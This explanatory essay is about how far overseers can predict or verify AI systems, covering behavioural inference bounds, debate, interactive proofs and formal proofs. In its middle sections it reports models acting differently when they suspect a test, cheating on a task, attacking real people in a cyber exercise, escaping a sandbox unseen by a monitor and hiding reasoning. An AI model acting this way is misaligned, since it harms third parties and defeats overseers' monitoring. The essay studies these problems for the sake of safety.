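Outcomes can be easier to predict than moves. The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to compare players, gives the expected score of a player rated D points above the opponent:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points it is about 0.99. As the gap grows, the weaker player finds the stronger one's moves harder to foresee, but the result becomes more certain.

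This forecast assumes that the stronger player is trying to win. A champion who has taken a bribe to lose to a beginner will almost certainly lose, despite having the higher rating. Skill makes a player more likely to get what they want, so knowing how capable an AI is helps an overseer predict its effects only if the overseer also knows what the AI is trying to achieve.

Even if we know an agent's goal, we can predict only the outcomes that the goal covers. We can't predict from the ratings whether the champion will sacrifice a queen on the way to winning. Similarly, if we know that a very capable AI aims to maximise a company's profits, we can expect high profits, but we can't tell whether it will earn them honestly.

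### What past behaviour leaves open

People usually judge what someone wants and believes from that person's past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much can be learned about an AI this way.

Their basic assumptions favour the observer. The AI always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world. The observer can see that utility, so the goal is known. The AI is also "grounded", which means that its beliefs about what each decision would do in its training environment match what actually happens there:

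P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d,

where V stands for all the recorded variables, P̂ for the AI's beliefs and P for the true probabilities. The observer knows these probabilities exactly, as if from unlimited data.

A grounded AI's decisions are predictable in its training environment. After the environment changes, Bellot and colleagues distinguish two degrees of predictability:

- The AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever internal model the AI has, as long as that model fits the data.
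- It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decisions that the observer rules out are the dangerous ones.

### Two internal models and opposite treatments

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels. The training data look like this, with every figure a percentage of all patients:

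| Blood pressure | Patients | Would recover with treatment 0 | Would recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Level 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 40% | 60% |

In training, the AI learns to prefer treatment 1. Suppose a hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the training data perfectly but disagree about these patients:

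| Internal model | Expected recovery with treatment 0 | Expected recovery with treatment 1 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| B | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The two models make the same predictions for the 40% of patients who would have been at level 1 anyway. Their predictions differ for the other 60%, because the training data never include those patients at level 1. The AI could believe anything about how those patients would do at level 1 without contradicting the data.

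We can work out how far the AI's preference could go in each direction. At one extreme, it believes that at level 1, treatment 0 would cure all of the unseen 60% and treatment 1 would cure none. Treatment 0 then has an expected recovery rate of 20% + 60% = 80%, against 40% for treatment 1, so the advantage of treatment 1 is −0.4. At the other extreme, it believes treatment 1 would cure everyone and treatment 0 only 20%, so the advantage of treatment 0 is −0.8. Since both of these bounds from the paper are negative, either treatment could look worse to the AI, and the observer can't rule out either one.

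When the AI has no other information about the patient, the theorem behind these bounds reduces to a short formula. Let z be the new condition, here level 1. The smallest possible advantage of decision d over decision d* is

P_d(recovery, z) − P_d*(recovery, z) − (1 − P_d*(z)).

The observer can rule out d* exactly when this is above zero for some d, which means the advantage d has already shown under the new condition is larger than the share of cases the observer has never seen under it. In the example, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2 and the unseen share is 0.6, which gives −0.4. If 80% of the patients had been at level 1 and the advantage had been 0.3, the result would have been +0.1, and the observer could have been sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

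Even with unlimited computing power and data on a billion more patients from the same hospital, the observer would not know which internal model the AI has. This limit does not depend on self-reference or the halting problem, since the AI never learns of the forecast and anyone can calculate what each internal model recommends. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, by contrast, had all the information about a program and was limited only by computation.

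The bounds cover every model that fits the data, however far-fetched. Under model B, treatment 0, which cured only half of the patients seen at level 1, cures all the others once they reach that level. Most doctors would probably consider model A more likely. The observer may still make a good guess, but the theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone.

### What would narrow the range

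The most direct remedy is a wider test. Researchers could give the AI simulated patients who take the second drug and record what it recommends. If they can't reproduce the new situation, they can still vary parts of it. Bellot and colleagues prove that data from several environments in which the AI is grounded give tighter bounds than data from one. (The theorems on world models point the same way, since they recover an agent's beliefs from its choices across many changes or goals.)

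Knowing how the environment works also helps. The bounds tighten if both the observer and the AI know that, after allowing for a third variable, no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Training records could show whether the AI has encountered the second drug and which results its training rewarded. Access to the AI's internals could in principle show directly whether it uses model A or model B. Bellot and colleagues think their results help justify research on designing and inferring such models.

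When the observer knows less, the bounds loosen. The paper recalculates the medical example under weaker assumptions:

| What the observer knows | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and its goal is known | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which is at least 90% likely to count a recorded recovery as healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
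| 90% of the new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

A bound of −1 means that the observer can't infer anything about the AI's preference from the data. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound is −1 in the last case, whatever the AI did before. It is also −1 if the observer doesn't know how the AI's own goal relates to the recorded one, which is the problem of the bribed champion again. The fourth row may be too pessimistic, because its method doesn't always find the tightest bounds.

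Some of an AI's beliefs can't be inferred from any record of its behaviour. Under one common definition, a decision is fair if the person it affects would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour is consistent with an AI that regards its decisions as fair in this sense, so an overseer can't use the record to establish that the AI believes its decisions are unfair.

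### Models that recognise tests

For an overseer, the most important change is usually from testing to real use. A model that behaves well in every test might behave well everywhere, or only when it believes it is being tested, and the results fit both explanations. If the model believed nearly every recorded case was a test, almost all of its behaviour outside tests is unseen, and the formula above gives a bound close to −1.

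The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studies how much this and other problems affect oversight. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test before release, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic' and can dodge monitoring?"). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

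The 96% figure does not show that the model concluded it was in a test, or that it behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

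Experiments can measure this directly by changing what a model knows about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and it covers only one artificial environment.

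A broader OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found an error in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in actual use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted success rates substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. Test results can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and an overseer can't correct for this without knowing what the model infers the test is for.

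### An attack with two explanations

A security incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to infer a model's beliefs from its actions. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

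The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It may have sincerely believed this and might have spared people it knew to be real, or it may have been using the simulation as an excuse for an attack it would have made anyway. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model's justifications were invalid, and that it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

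This is evidence against an innocent mistake, although a model's answers may not reflect the beliefs that guide its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being in a test. We can expect the improvement to carry over to real use if it came from training, but it may not if it came from test awareness.

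One way to separate such explanations is to collect evidence outside formal tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use is especially valuable because it includes cases the model has less reason to take for tests, though it can't show what the model would do in situations that haven't come up yet.

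### Reasoning that leaves fewer traces

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives an overseer some evidence about their beliefs and goals. If the medical AI wrote that treatment 0 works better at level 1, the observer would have reason to think it uses model B. This evidence is becoming less complete. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in AISI's tests had solved only problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and don't measure how much of a model's reasoning on other tasks is hidden.

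AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to omit content, the test doesn't show how often they do so on their own.

Another experiment used a monitor that saw a model's actions but not its reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest simulated sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

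Researchers at OpenAI expect written reasoning to become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text in pretraining, the first stage of training, they also get better at reasoning without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also increase its control over what it writes. A model's ability to reason without writing and its control over what it writes are both imperfect measures of how well a monitor would do in practice. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than they anticipated.

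### Forecasts that rely on limited ability

AI companies have to make forecasts despite these gaps. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones, and alignment tests. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

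METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because their safeguards or alignment training were good. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. It gave no probability of misalignment, and its criticism doesn't show that the models are misaligned. METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

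METR's main reason is the chess forecast applied to the weaker player. We can predict that a beginner won't beat a champion without knowing whether the beginner wants to win. Similarly, an overseer can predict that a model without the ability to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its goals. The overseer doesn't have to infer those goals from the model's behaviour, but the forecast holds only until the model becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

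## Checking answers one could not have produced

A forecast that relies on an AI's weakness can no longer be relied on once the AI becomes strong. Checking its answers can still work then, because the overseer can confirm that an answer is correct without foreseeing it or knowing how the AI found it. For example, the overseer can quickly confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors. Many other questions have no known check that short, but a checker can sometimes make up for that by asking follow-up questions.

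In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has little computing time, can toss coins and doesn't trust the prover. If the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. If it is false, every prover, however powerful, has only a small chance of doing so.

### Checking a sum with three random numbers

The sum-check protocol, which four computer scientists devised around 1990, shows how this works. Take the polynomial

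g(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc.

The prover claims that the function's values at the eight inputs where a, b and c are each 0 or 1 add up to 12. A verifier could easily add eight values, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, here 1,009, so that the verifier has a finite set of numbers to choose from.

1. The prover adds up g over b and c only, and sends the result as a polynomial in a: 8a³ + 2a + 1. The verifier tries a = 0 and a = 1, gets 1 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 12.
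2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 3. The polynomial gives 223, so the prover must now show that g(3, b, c) adds up to 223 over b and c.
3. The prover sends 111 + b. Its values at 0 and 1 are 111 and 112, which add up to 223. The verifier picks b = 4, which gives 115.
4. The prover sends 54 + 7c. Its values are 54 and 61, which add up to 115. The verifier picks c = 10, which gives 124.
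5. The verifier works out g(3, 4, 10) directly. It is 54 + 30 + 40 = 124, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 13. It has to start with a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, such as 8a³ + 3a + 1. At a = 3 this gives 226 instead of the true 223, so the prover has a second false claim to defend. It can send 111 + 4b, which gives 127 at b = 4 instead of 115, and then 54 + 19c, which gives 244 at c = 10. The verifier's own calculation gives 124, so it rejects the claim.

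A lying prover goes undetected only if one of the random numbers is a point where a false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, and the verifier rejects any message whose degree is too high. The three messages have degrees of at most 3, 1 and 1, so the chance that a lie goes undetected is at most 5/1,009, or about 0.5%. With a prime near 2⁶¹ instead of 1,009, that chance is below one in 10¹⁷.

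The protocol fails if the prover can predict the verifier. A prover who knew that the verifier would choose a = 3 could send 8a³ + 2a² − 5a + 4. Its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 9, which add up to the false total of 13, and its value at 3 is the true one, 223. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the exchange, and the verifier would accept the false total.

### How much a weak verifier can confirm

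Sum-check also works for logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A formula equals 1 for each assignment that satisfies it and 0 for every other, so the sum over all assignments counts the solutions. A prover can use sum-check to show that a formula has no solutions, and nobody knows a short certificate for that claim in general. With 100 variables, the verifier reads 100 short messages and evaluates the formula once.

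In 1992 Adi Shamir published the theorem IP = PSPACE, which establishes exactly which questions this method can settle. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs with a verifier whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows in the same way, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. One example is whether the first player wins a board game with a turn limit under perfect play.

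The theorem, IP = PSPACE, limits the verifier's work but not the prover's, which can be enormous. It therefore establishes what an overseer could check if an AI could produce the proof. It also implies that interactive proofs of this kind can settle only questions in PSPACE. All of those questions are decidable, so no such proof can settle the halting problem.

### A proof of 17 million lines

When an answer comes with a complete formal proof, the overseer doesn't need to ask questions. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge wrote it with the company's AI, Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

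Mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the formal statement was correct, the code compiled, the code proved that statement and no other, and the proof was valid. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in just over three minutes on 64.

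People could know the argument was correct without having foreseen it or understanding it. They only had to be sure of the statement and the checking program, which were both much smaller than the argument.

The statement takes up a few lines and defines the hypothesis as the claim that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of the proof's 175,187 files contain everything it is meant to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement in July 2025, before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument.

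Other statements are harder to trust. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of this version could pass the checker. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof, as with Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture.

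Xena also covers 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code could easily assume so. Even when a statement is complete, it may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In a recently announced formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an older theorem in algebra, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

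### Trust in the checking program

Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel approves every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models found a series of bugs in the kernel and in other Lean checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen one do this without being told to, but responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

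That guarantee has limits. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that the proof assumes the consistency of a form of set theory. Gödel's second theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. A bug in the software that compiles or runs con-leche could also produce a wrong verdict, so its developers wrote a second version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely.

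Claude also wrote con-leche, under close human supervision. Other people wrote several of the other checkers that accepted the proof, so an overseer who hesitates to rely on an AI's checker for the same AI's proof does not have to rely on con-leche alone. To get a false theorem past all the checkers, an AI would need a single proof that exploits a flaw in each of them.

### Debate between two AIs

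Most questions people ask an AI have no formal statement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that interactive proofs need a precisely defined task, and that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult a "black box" such as human judgment. Sum-check shows why, because its verifier has to evaluate a formula at numbers such as 3 and 10, and a person who can answer yes-or-no questions about a contract can't give an answer for "3".

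A second prover can replace the algebra. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AIs argue for different answers and a human judge chooses the winner. One of their examples is a dispute over the number of primes below some large number. Suppose one AI, Alice, says there are 78,498 below a million. She must also say how many are below 500,000. If her total is false, her count for at least one half of the range is false too, and the other AI, Bob, says which. They then halve that part of the range and repeat the process, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, without counting the others.

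Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time can settle every question in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect debaters. For human judges, the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they call empirical. In their first experiment, a classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time without a debate, and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels.

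The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which no AI has. In the 2023 version, the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions however long the argument is. This version requires the debaters to be able to write out the full reasoning in a form that people could check with enough time.

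A judge can decide a debate by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation made of simple logical steps, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob either accepts the calculation or points to a step he says is wrong. If there are a billion steps, the judge needs to read only 33 bits, 30 to identify the step Bob means and three for that step's inputs and result.

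### Errors that nobody can locate

Bob can do his part in that example because he can recalculate each step. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false.

Prime numbers again give a simple example. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can use a fast test to show that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor x to find out which, and he may not have enough time. He can only tell the judge that there is an error somewhere, and a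 dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. He estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, and she has to pick a claim whose probability he has set too high or too low. With 100 ranges, Bob might give each a 1% chance of containing a factor. If Alice can't find the factors either, she can't show that any of his estimates is badly wrong, and she gets almost no reward. Bob needs more computing power than Alice to make these estimates, but the theorem limits how much more.

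An honest Alice is sure of a reward only if her argument is "stable". In the paper's definition, if each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fixed number. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, because an error in any one step is enough to ruin it. With ρ = 4 and five levels of argument, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, and for larger values of ρ the guarantee is far smaller. Bob's estimates have to be precise enough for such small rewards to matter, which makes his task more expensive.

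This kind of debate therefore seems better suited to weighing a body of evidence than to checking a long chain of deductions. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is correct. The original version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of its authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### Experiments with weaker judges

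The theorems assume a judge who decides simple questions correctly. Several experiments from 2026 tested what happens when the judge is a person or a weaker AI.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. One model gave an answer and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no clear difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it, though five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule. A single criticism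 gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Judging is harder during training, because a model rewarded for convincing the judge will learn to exploit its mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic raised its peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near the peak for longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words.

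People may benefit more from debate than weaker AIs do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements. Guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% is still a poor basis for oversight. Groups that used weighted voting reached 65.3%.

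Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. These models are all outdated, so the figures may not apply to current ones, but a company that uses an older model to supervise a newer one would face the same kind of gap.

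### A correct answer from a system that may misbehave

Checking a system's answer does not check anything else the system does. For example, a file can prove a true theorem and still contain harmful code. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at another AI-written proof, 13 million lines long, the author ran the code only inside a sandbox, because it could in theory have deleted every file on the computer. The Lean community took a similar precaution, checking the Riemann proof using an exported copy that could not run any commands.

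Checking also leaves an AI free to choose among the answers that pass. A company that asks for any supplier below a certain price can confirm the price, but not whether the AI picked that supplier for reasons of its own. The company could add requirements, but it would have to think of them and state each one precisely.

Showing that an AI will act safely takes more than checking its answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what an AI company would have to show before trusting an AI working on its research and development not to sabotage that research. The AI must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must mean that it is mostly honest. It must also stay about as honest after it starts work, and the work must be able to tolerate some errors. The experiments with judges bear mainly on whether being good at debate means being honest. The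 claim that the AI will stay about as honest is a forecast about how it will act in new situations, which past behaviour alone can't guarantee.

### Limits that new algorithms can remove

Some arguments that AI is impossible to check depend on certain problems being hard, which researchers believe but have not proved. In October 2026, a well-known belief of this kind turned out to be false.

It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that for some c above zero, every method needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps. OpenAI's AI found a faster method, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. Apart from a much smaller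 factor, its running time is

2 to the power O(n × log log n / √log n).

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every c. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and Cook (2026) reported a simpler one a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These refutations invalidate arguments that used the hypothesis to show that many other problems need exponential time, including finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other.

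This doesn't make 3-SAT easy. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is still about 0.97 for a million variables, and it falls to one half only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶. P versus NP remains open, so the proofs that checking an AI's alignment is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard still count against a fast general method. A good enough algorithm would remove that obstacle too.

The diagonal arguments don't assume that any problem is hard, so better software can't remove the limits they establish. A cleverer method will still fail, but on a different case.

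Safety measures can depend on unproved assumptions too. An encrypted channel keeps an AI from reading its overseer's messages only while the AI can't break the encryption. Sum-check's error bound of 5/1,009 holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as the prover can't foresee the verifier's random numbers, because the bound comes from counting the points where two polynomials can agree.
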